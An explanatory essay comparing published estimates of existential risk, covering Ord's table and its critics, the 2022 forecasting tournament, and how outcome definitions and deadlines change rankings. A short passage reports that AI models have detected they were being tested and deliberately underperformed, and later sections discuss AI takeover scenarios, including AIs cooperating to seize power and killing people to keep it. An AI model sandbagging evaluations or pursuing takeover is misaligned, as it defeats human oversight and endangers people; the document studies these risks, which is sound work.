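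Covid-19 exposed weaknesses in the World Health Organization and its American counterpart, and governments spent disappointingly little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. But several vaccines were ready within a year, and the previous record was ten years. Ord was also encouraged by better air filtration and by genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens, though he worried that AI would help more people make biological weapons.

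The AI systems that most concerned Ord in 2020 learned to win games by pursuing a score. Language models seemed safer in some ways, because they were trained on a lot of text about human values and did not inherently pursue goals. Governments were also paying attention, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other.

Ord gave no new probabilities, explaining that he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. With rounding that coarse, the risk from nuclear war could triple and still appear in the table as 1 in 1,000.

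One of the reassuring developments has since become less reassuring. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord says developers have combined language models with the older trial-and-error training, so the models again behave as if they have goals. Some have detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed badly. *The Precipice* called AI the most speculative of the major risks, and Ord now considers it "certainly less speculative", though he accepts that some capable researchers think the danger is overblown. He believes AI poses the greatest risk now, especially this decade, but does not know which risk will be greatest in 70 years.

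In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. In 2020 he gave smarter-than-human AI a 50% chance of arriving within a century, and he now gives a similar chance to an at least equally demanding milestone within 12 years. The first factor in his calculation, the chance that such AI arrives within the century, should therefore be higher. If it were 90% and the chance of losing control were still 20%, the risk from AI would be 18%. This only illustrates how much the timing matters, because the second factor may have changed too.

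### Objections to reading the table

Aird welcomed the table but thought that Ord understated the uncertainty. Even after years of research, a person might not know the right power of ten for such an estimate. An estimate of 10% could be a hundred times too high, though not a hundred times too low. One reader replied that Ord's margin of a factor of 3 is what rounding to the nearest power of ten implies. That may explain the margin, but it doesn't show that Ord chose the right power of ten.

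The scope of the AI entry is also unclear. Ord's chapter concentrates on a system that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals. Aird lists other possibilities, such as an AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, one that faithfully serves a would-be dictator, or one that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect. If Ord left some of these out of the 1 in 10, his estimate for AI as a whole would be higher. His explanation in the interview, that humanity might not remain in charge of its future, could cover a gradual handover of power to machines, but it leaves unclear whether he counts a human dictator who uses AI.

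Aird was also surprised by some of the smaller entries. Ord gives "other environmental damage", such as biodiversity loss and resource depletion, the same probability as nuclear war and ten times that of natural pandemics. Aird suspected that this was too high but admitted having no real argument. A study that Ord cites in the book gives the suspicion some support, as it found that losing every pollinator would reduce global crop production by only 3–8%. The "other" row is even more striking. Its five dangers share a probability of 2%, so at least one of them must have a probability of about 0.4% or more, at least four times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

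Aird's remaining worry was that readers would anchor on the figures, adjusting too little from a number they had already seen.

### Fodor's lower estimates

In 2020, James Fodor reassessed the two largest named risks and objected that Ord never explains in his book how he derived the probabilities. Fodor broke each catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each step, and multiplied the estimates. For engineered pandemics, he gave a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible. If one is, he estimated a 10% chance that making it becomes feasible within a century, a 20% chance that someone then makes and releases it, a 10% chance that public health measures fail, and a 10% chance that medicine fails. The result is 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, which is less than one ten-thousandth of Ord's figure.

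Fodor mainly argues that a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave only about 7,000, whereas epidemics and conquest killed up to 90% of the population in parts of the Americas without ending civilisation there. This is a good reason to doubt extinction, but Ord's estimate also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, which Fodor's calculation leaves out. The very low first step explains only part of the disagreement, because raising it from 1% to 50% would still leave Fodor's figure more than 300 times below Ord's.

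Fodor estimated the risk from AI in four steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with different numbers for the same steps. Each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| People develop AGI within a century | 50% | 80% |
| It gains the power to take over | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% |
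| **All four** | **0.05%** | **1.2%** |

The biggest disagreement is over the last step. Fodor thinks an AI's goals could change over time, as people's do, so its rule might not last. Shah sees no reason to expect that a system hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later change in humanity's favour. Replacing only Fodor's figure for this step with Shah's would raise Fodor's result almost tenfold, to 0.5%.

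Fodor and Shah also disagree about power. Fodor argues that Hitler and Stalin rose by taking over existing institutions and winning loyalty, which takes more than intelligence and would be hard for a machine without a body. Shah answers that AI might come to surpass humans at whatever abilities let someone dominate the world. Shah also expects many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, and thinks they could take over by cooperating. On that assumption, Shah gives power and motive a combined probability of 10%, and the total rises to about 8%, close to Ord's 10%. Shah's estimate is therefore 1.2% or about 8%, depending on how the scenario is divided up.

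Fodor also doubted that the methods of 2020 could handle tasks that have no clear measure of success. Shah bet that AI systems would do so within five years, and by March 2023 he thought ChatGPT's success had settled the matter. But Fodor had already allowed a 50% chance of AGI, so this progress does little to resolve the doubts about power, motive and permanence.

A 0.05% risk from AI would be half the risk that Ord's table gives for nuclear war. With both of Fodor's figures, the table's total risk would still be about 5.6%, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which Fodor did not reassess.

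### Where the burden of proof lies

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader criticism in "Exaggerating the risks", a series of blog posts on climate change, AI and engineered pandemics. He argues that estimates as high as Ord's need detailed scientific support, and that the arguments offered for them do not provide enough.

Ord had discussed this kind of demand with Wiblin and colleagues in 2020. He rejects starting with a tiny probability and raising it only when someone proves the danger. He thinks people should start from a realistic overall impression and adjust it as evidence comes in, and he considers near-certainty that humans will stay in control a strong claim in itself. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats zero as the neutral answer, but it does not justify 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics or any other particular number. Ord accepts that people who start from different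 impressions may not end up agreeing when there is so little evidence, which leaves Thorstad's complaint about the support for individual figures largely unanswered.

Will MacAskill, who puts the total risk this century at about 1%, disagrees with Ord about the starting probability that this century is the most important. If humanity could last for a million centuries, MacAskill reasons, that probability is about one in a million, and only very strong evidence could make it likely. Ord replies that some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early century is more likely to be decisive than a late one. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, and Ord uses this to start from close to 1 in 20. Even someone who gave Ord's reasoning only a 10% chance of being right would start from about 1 in 200. These figures are not estimates of catastrophe, because the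 present could also be especially important as the time when humanity finally makes itself safe.

### Aird's database

In early 2020 Aird knew of only one other set of estimates, the 2008 Oxford survey, that covered nearly as many causes as Ord's. Aird thought that people who cared about humanity's long-term future had made many strategic decisions without first collecting and criticising a wide range of estimates. In April 2020 Aird published the database of existential risk estimates, which remains the main attempt to do this. It contains personal guesses, survey results, forecasts and models from many authors, who considered different outcomes and deadlines.

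## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts

Ord's table gives one person's estimates, whereas the XPT's organisers collected forecasts from 169 people. The participants worked on them from June to 31 October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the tournament worked

Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar must have swapped these numbers by mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI. The superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or performed very well in later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons, and about 15 studied existential risk in general. Williams warns that the biological group, which included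 eight graduate students, is not representative of its field.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined an online team of their own kind, either superforecasters or experts, discussed the questions and could change their answers.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions again and made new forecasts.
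4. Participants saw the forecasts and arguments of the other teams, and could revise their own answers one last time.

The tournament had 59 questions, on subjects from the price of green hydrogen to human extinction. Each team also wrote a summary of its strongest arguments for high and low forecasts. According to Clancy, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded people who wrote persuasive reasons. For later years they used reciprocal scoring, so participants also had to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who believed AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 could enter 10% as their own forecast and still get an excellent score by predicting that the superforecasters' median would be 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

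The score therefore did not depend directly on the participant's own forecast of extinction. The organisers hoped that predicting others' views would make participants think harder about the question, and they had some evidence that people who are good at such predictions also make accurate short-range forecasts. But nobody earned more money by giving a better probability of extinction, so the incentive to be accurate was weaker for these forecasts than for the short-range ones.

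The teams debated the risk of a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, but not the worst biological outcomes. Williams explains that participants answered questions about the worst outcomes in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, and that the published medians come from the second survey.

### What the two groups forecast for 2100

The table gives each group's median probability by 2100, from the institute's own summaries. A dash means that the summaries give no expert median.

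| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| **All causes** | **9%** | **20%** | **1%** | **6%** |

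The experts' figure for each cause comes from specialists in that risk: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for pathogens. The experts' columns therefore don't show how any one group ranked the risks. The numbers also depend on which experts are asked. For extinction from nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 0.19% among experts in other fields and 0.7% among general existential-risk researchers, compared with 0.55% among nuclear specialists. The superforecasters' columns are easier to compare because mostly the same people rated every risk.

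In both columns for extinction, the risk from AI is about five times the risk from nuclear weapons. The specialists' figures for both risks are seven to eight times the superforecasters', so the two groups disagree about the size of the risks but barely about the ratio between them. Ord considers an existential catastrophe from AI 100 times as likely as one from nuclear war, so Hadshar's claim that the superforecasters also agree with him about these ratios is too strong. Some of the difference between his ratio and the superforecasters' may come from his wider definition, which includes catastrophes with survivors.

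The groups disagree much more about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was 38 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. The specialists' figures make it three times as likely, a ratio similar to Ord's, and rank engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons. Williams writes that every group, including the domain experts, considered biological risks less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons, but this doesn't match the specialists' medians. Only seven biological experts took part, so one or two different answers could change the order.

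For nuclear weapons and pathogens, the relative gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts widens as the outcome gets worse. The nuclear experts' probability of a catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one.

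Clancy reports median forecasts of 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among experts that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. For extinction from pathogens of all kinds, the experts' forecast was 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Yet Williams found that the groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for these dangers. Alternatively, the experts may have had other dangers in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen.

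These gaps can change practical conclusions. Clancy converted the biological forecasts into annual risks to judge whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm. The experts' annual probability of extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, faster science is harmful in one version of Clancy's model if humanity's future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to be harmful.

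The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. The two figures can differ because a different person may give the middle answer to each question, and because the total can include causes that the organisers did not ask about. Dividing the 0.38% for AI by 1% therefore does not give AI's share of the superforecasters' total risk.

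The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave a high estimate for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. Part of the disagreement over AI may therefore come from general differences in how fragile people think humanity is. Such differences would affect the size of people's estimates more than how they rank the risks.

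### Few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" among the participants. Even the most active mostly kept their views, despite the money on offer for persuading others. The organisers had expected the participants to learn from each other. The superforecasters could have picked up technical knowledge from the experts, and the experts could have learned to use probabilities better.

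Much of the argument about AI was over whether a machine could kill almost everyone and why it would, questions neither side could settle by looking up facts. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down isolated tribes. Others answered that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or might kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

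On nuclear war, participants disagreed even about the base rate. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, of which there had been one or two in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. One team wrote that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

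Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of agreement would be puzzling if the participants had weighed all the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

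Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, gives a more practical explanation, quoted in a reader's comment on Hadshar's summary. He thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions, and that most discussions stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Many superforecasters believed that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the person accepted that the problem might be solvable.

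Both explanations could be true. If McCluskey is right, a longer debate on fewer questions might have brought the groups closer, so the disagreement may be resolvable. Because the groups didn't agree, the final medians are mostly the opinions people brought with them. Another comment on Hadshar's summary quotes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, which reported that the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and that most still did not want to change their answers.

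### People who predicted others well gave lower risks

The superforecasters did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring. Within both groups, the people with the best scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar gives the medians for the top fifth of each group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the best-scoring superforecasters gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, and the best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. For a catastrophe from AI, the best-scoring superforecasters gave 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for their whole group, and the best-scoring AI experts gave 3%, compared with 12% for theirs.

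If people who understand others' views also forecast the distant future better, these lower estimates deserve more weight. The institute considers this plausible but says the evidence is insufficient because reciprocal scoring is new. It also points out that the superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their colleagues thought.

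People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate may predict the medians badly even if that estimate is right. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, but this doesn't show that they misjudged AI. The top fifth of AI experts also consisted of only five people, too few to support a precise figure such as 0.24%.

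### Uneven effort and dropout

Several participants described the tournament in comments on the institute's posts. One, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. One teammate said humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Someone else predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. But one participant found most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after some people had dropped out.

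Even participants who took the work seriously found it hard to keep going. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, but feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and would have liked calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions.

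A few absurd answers hardly affect the median of 88 superforecasters, but they could matter much more in a group of 7 or 13 experts. Low effort by many forecasters would be a more serious problem than a few absurd answers, because the median would then reflect first impressions rather than months of thought.

According to another comment on the announcement, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. The commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more willing to believe in extinction from AI. Dropout was just as uneven in the surveys on pathogens. Williams reports that between the first survey and the second, the number of superforecasters fell from 89 to 73 and the number of biological experts from 14 to 7.

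Hadshar's separate medians for people who answered the survey after the tournament suggest how much the loss of participants could matter. They use the forecasts these people made during the tournament. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.225% among these superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, and 2% among these AI experts, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The people who stayed to the end were somewhat less worried than their groups as a whole, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the commenter were right. These differences are small compared with the gap between superforecasters and experts, but they show that the second digit of a figure such as 0.38% means very little.

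### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute compared them with the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The full tournament had 172 questions by this count, which apparently treats each deadline as a separate question. The institute gives the main results in a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

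Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The next table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
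| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

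Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though even the medians did no better than extending the trend.

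The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and the probabilities they gave to any of the long-run risks. The accuracy results therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI or the experts' 3%. Clancy, who called the tournament's forecasts the best available, leaned towards the superforecasters' estimates in 2024. However, superforecasters are usually trusted because of their record on short-run questions, and they did no better than the experts on the tournament's short-run questions.

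The errors about AI progress give a good reason to raise the probability of extinction from AI to anyone who set it low because they expected AI to remain weak for decades. But many participants had other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and an AI's score in a mathematics competition is almost no evidence about that. Expecting faster progress would probably not have closed the gap between the groups. In the survey after the tournament, among participants who assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts.

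The mix of questions also limits what we can learn from the results. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little change. That approach is useful for predicting the next three years, but it may be a poor guide to an unprecedented catastrophe.

The next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. A clear answer would be further evidence about which group better understood the pace of AI. We may learn less from it about extinction, because the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Where their forecasts for 2030 matched, the outcome cannot show which of them was right about 2100.

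## How the definition of the outcome changes the ranking

AI ranks higher as the outcome gets worse. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about eight causes in their 2008 survey. AI came seventh for a disaster that kills at least a million people (a 10% chance), joint fifth for one that kills a billion (5%), and joint first for extinction (also 5%). In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters also placed AI behind nuclear war for a catastrophe but ahead of it for extinction.

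### How often a catastrophe would end in extinction

Dividing a cause's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives roughly the chance that a catastrophe from that cause would kill everyone. The table shows this ratio for the XPT's forecasts for 2100, most of which Hadshar reports, and for the 2008 survey, where the catastrophe is a billion deaths.

| Cause | XPT superforecasters | XPT specialists in each risk | 2008 survey |
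|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% | 100% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | – | 20% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | – | 1% |
| Other natural hazards | 9% | – | – |

The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but their figures imply that an AI catastrophe would be nearly ten times more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. Their estimate of extinction risk is five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons only because they expected an AI catastrophe to be more severe.

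These percentages are ratios of medians, which can differ greatly from a typical forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction probabilities of 0.5%, 0.02% and 0.1%, respectively. Their individual ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 50%, 1% and 1%, so the median ratio is 1%. But the median for catastrophe is 2% and the median for extinction is 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 5%, and none of the three holds that view. The 100% for AI in 2008 is probably misleading in this way, since it would mean that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would always kill everyone.

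The ratio also depends on the deadline. Among superforecasters, AI's ratio was 1% for 2030, 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. The tenfold gap between AI and nuclear war for 2100 is large enough to take seriously, but the 18% is only a rough figure.

### Why most disasters leave survivors

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez explains why wars and pandemics would rarely kill everyone. Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors could live on stored food and supplies for one to ten years while they learned to farm and fish. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when a disaster leaves somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive.

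Extinction is also less likely if the survivors are scattered in many groups. Suppose that 99.9% of humanity dies and the remaining eight million people live in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which is roughly true of local droughts and epidemics. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction would be 45%. However, Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

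The assumption of independence would fail if a hostile AI searched for survivors. This is the best reason to expect a higher ratio for AI, but some XPT participants doubted that an AI would have a motive to search. One team's summary, quoted by Hadshar, adds that AIs would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, since people could be useful. These are reasons to lower the probability of extinction, but not the probability of a permanent loss of control.

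### When people survive but lose control

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* contains an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, of how often a takeover would lead to extinction. Greenblatt considers cases in which AIs that defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. In such cases, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die on average, and gives extinction within 300 years a probability of about 25%. This comes from three possible causes:

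- **Industrial expansion (15%).** The AIs build on such a scale that they make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans.
- **The takeover itself (about 5%).** Killing people helps the AIs to gain or keep power.
- **A desire to kill people (4%).** The AIs have acquired goals that concern humans specifically.

The probability isn't higher because the AIs could keep people alive so easily. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for them to do it. Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to spare people, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it.

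Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and the result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader replied that the chance of AIs caring even a little was no more than 10–15%, which would mean that industrial expansion alone would kill everyone in most takeovers. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back as the factories spread. On average, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

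Counting every permanent takeover, rather than only those that kill everyone, makes AI's figure four times as high if a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, but less than a fifth higher if 85% do. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) supports a large difference. Its rough estimates, based on sets of comparable events, make AI control of the world far more likely than extinction, with existential risk somewhere between the two. The figure for pandemics would hardly change, because a virus cannot take control of the survivors.

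People also disagree about what counts as disempowerment. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent, who thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The 25% therefore combines several outcomes and probably more than one cause.

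A wider definition of the outcome can also bring opposing groups much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which could mean extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The longer period, and not only the wider definition, must explain part of the change.

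### When civilisation collapses but might recover

For nuclear war and climate change, the wider definition matters mainly because of collapse, so the estimates depend heavily on the chance of recovery.

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 list gives nuclear war and climate change each a 5% chance of starting a path to extinction or permanent collapse, but only a 0.005% and 0.01% chance, respectively, of ending there. These figures imply that humanity would fail to recover from only 1 in 1,000 such nuclear wars and 1 in 500 such climate disasters. If it failed to recover from 1 in 10 of either, both estimates would rise to 0.5%. The estimate for nuclear war would then be 100 times as high, with no change in the likelihood of war itself.

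The superforecasters' medians can show how pessimistic someone would have to be for nuclear war to overtake AI. Let *u* be the chance that humanity never recovers from a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and assume it is the same for both causes. The probability of an existential catastrophe is then:

- nuclear war: 0.074% + 3.926% × *u*
- AI: 0.38% + 1.75% × *u*

Nuclear war and AI rank equally when *u* is about 14%, and AI ranks first at any lower value. This calculation leaves out AI takeovers that kill few people. If extinction from AI always follows a takeover, and Greenblatt is right that only a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, the 0.38% chance of extinction implies a 1.52% chance of takeover. *u* would then have to be at least 37% for nuclear war to rank as high as AI.

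Even 14% looks high, because a catastrophe that barely meets the XPT's threshold leaves about 90% of humanity alive. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water, power and government would all fail worldwide even if half of humanity died. But that scenario involved no damage to infrastructure or the climate, and a nuclear war would damage both. Rodriguez also set aside whether survivors might stagnate indefinitely. Someone very pessimistic about recovery could therefore reasonably rank nuclear war above AI. The XPT's medians do not allow the same calculation for climate change, because the organisers did not ask how likely it was to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

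### A catastrophe with a million deaths

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower threshold in its survey of 272 experts, which researchers at MIT helped to run. The survey was a three-round Delphi study, held between September and November 2025, in which experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could then revise their own. For each area of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

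An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage in another area, such as privacy or democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% from false or misleading information. The last figure is plausible if catastrophe can mean $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracies, but it would be extraordinarily high as a forecast of 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths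 than to one million. The experts' estimates could therefore cover outcomes as different as a very expensive wave of cybercrime and a permanent dictatorship.

Forecasts from tournaments with stricter definitions put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, so the experts' highest figure is more than 60 times the top of that range. The lower threshold is one reason for the gap. Another is that Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the XPT's published figures are medians. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The figures for each area cannot be added to get a total for AI, because the areas overlap and the experts did not estimate a combined probability.

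If a catastrophe is defined as at least one million deaths, AI might rank low among the causes. The 2008 respondents thought a natural pandemic six times as likely as AI to kill that many people. The threshold is easy to overlook because the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the number of risks that have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome and defines "catastrophic" only further down.

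### How to tell whether two figures describe the same outcome

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that "p(doom)", the probability of disaster from AI, can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It then lists estimates from 10–20% to 99.99%, mostly without saying which outcome each person meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The XPT's superforecasters would agree that AI doom is less likely if "doom" and "nuclear Holocaust" both mean the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, but not if both mean extinction.

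A practical test is to check whether a few borderline events would count towards both figures. The table shows the results for five of the questions behind published estimates.

| Question | Two million dead, then recovery | Two billion dead within five years, then recovery | Sudden collapse to 100 million people, who never rebuild | Permanent AI takeover, few deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, catastrophic outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
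| XPT, catastrophe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| XPT, extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summit survey | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

If an event counts towards only one of the figures, the next step is to judge how much of that figure's probability it accounts for. A bloodless takeover could account for most of the probability in the AI figure.

Definitions cannot explain some differences between forecasts. A consistent forecaster must give a broad outcome at least as high a probability as a narrower one that it includes. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a Metaculus forecast of 0.17% for a biological disaster that kills more than 95% of humanity by 2100, and the XPT biological experts' forecast of 1.01% for extinction by the same date. The Metaculus forecast is lower even though it covers the broader outcome, so the two groups must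 disagree about the risk itself.

Ord's 10% for AI is harder to compare with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because his outcome is broader and his figure is 26 times as high. If a quarter of Ord's cases ended in extinction, as Greenblatt's estimate would suggest, his figure for extinction would be 2.5%. That is still almost seven times the superforecasters' figure, and Ord's deadline, which is about 20 years later, probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

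## How time horizons change the comparison

Two people who agree completely about a danger will give different probabilities if one estimates the risk over the next ten years and the other over the next hundred. Published estimates use at least five kinds of time horizon.

| Deadline | Estimates that use it |
|---|---|
| Ten years or less | The MIT study's five-year questions; the XPT's forecasts for 2030 |
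| 2070 | The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 5% for an existential catastrophe from AI |
| 2100 | The 2008 Oxford survey; the XPT's longest forecasts; Metaculus |
| About 2120 | Ord's table; Fodor's reply to it |
| No date | Bostrom's lower bound of 25%; AI researchers' 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |

Writers often put these figures side by side. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists Ord's odds for the next 100 years next to the AI researchers' 5%, which has no deadline. The missing deadline probably matters little here. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the researchers' survey, about a quarter of respondents in 2023 were asked the extinction question with a 100-year limit. Their median was also 5%, and the chance for all time is presumably at least as high.

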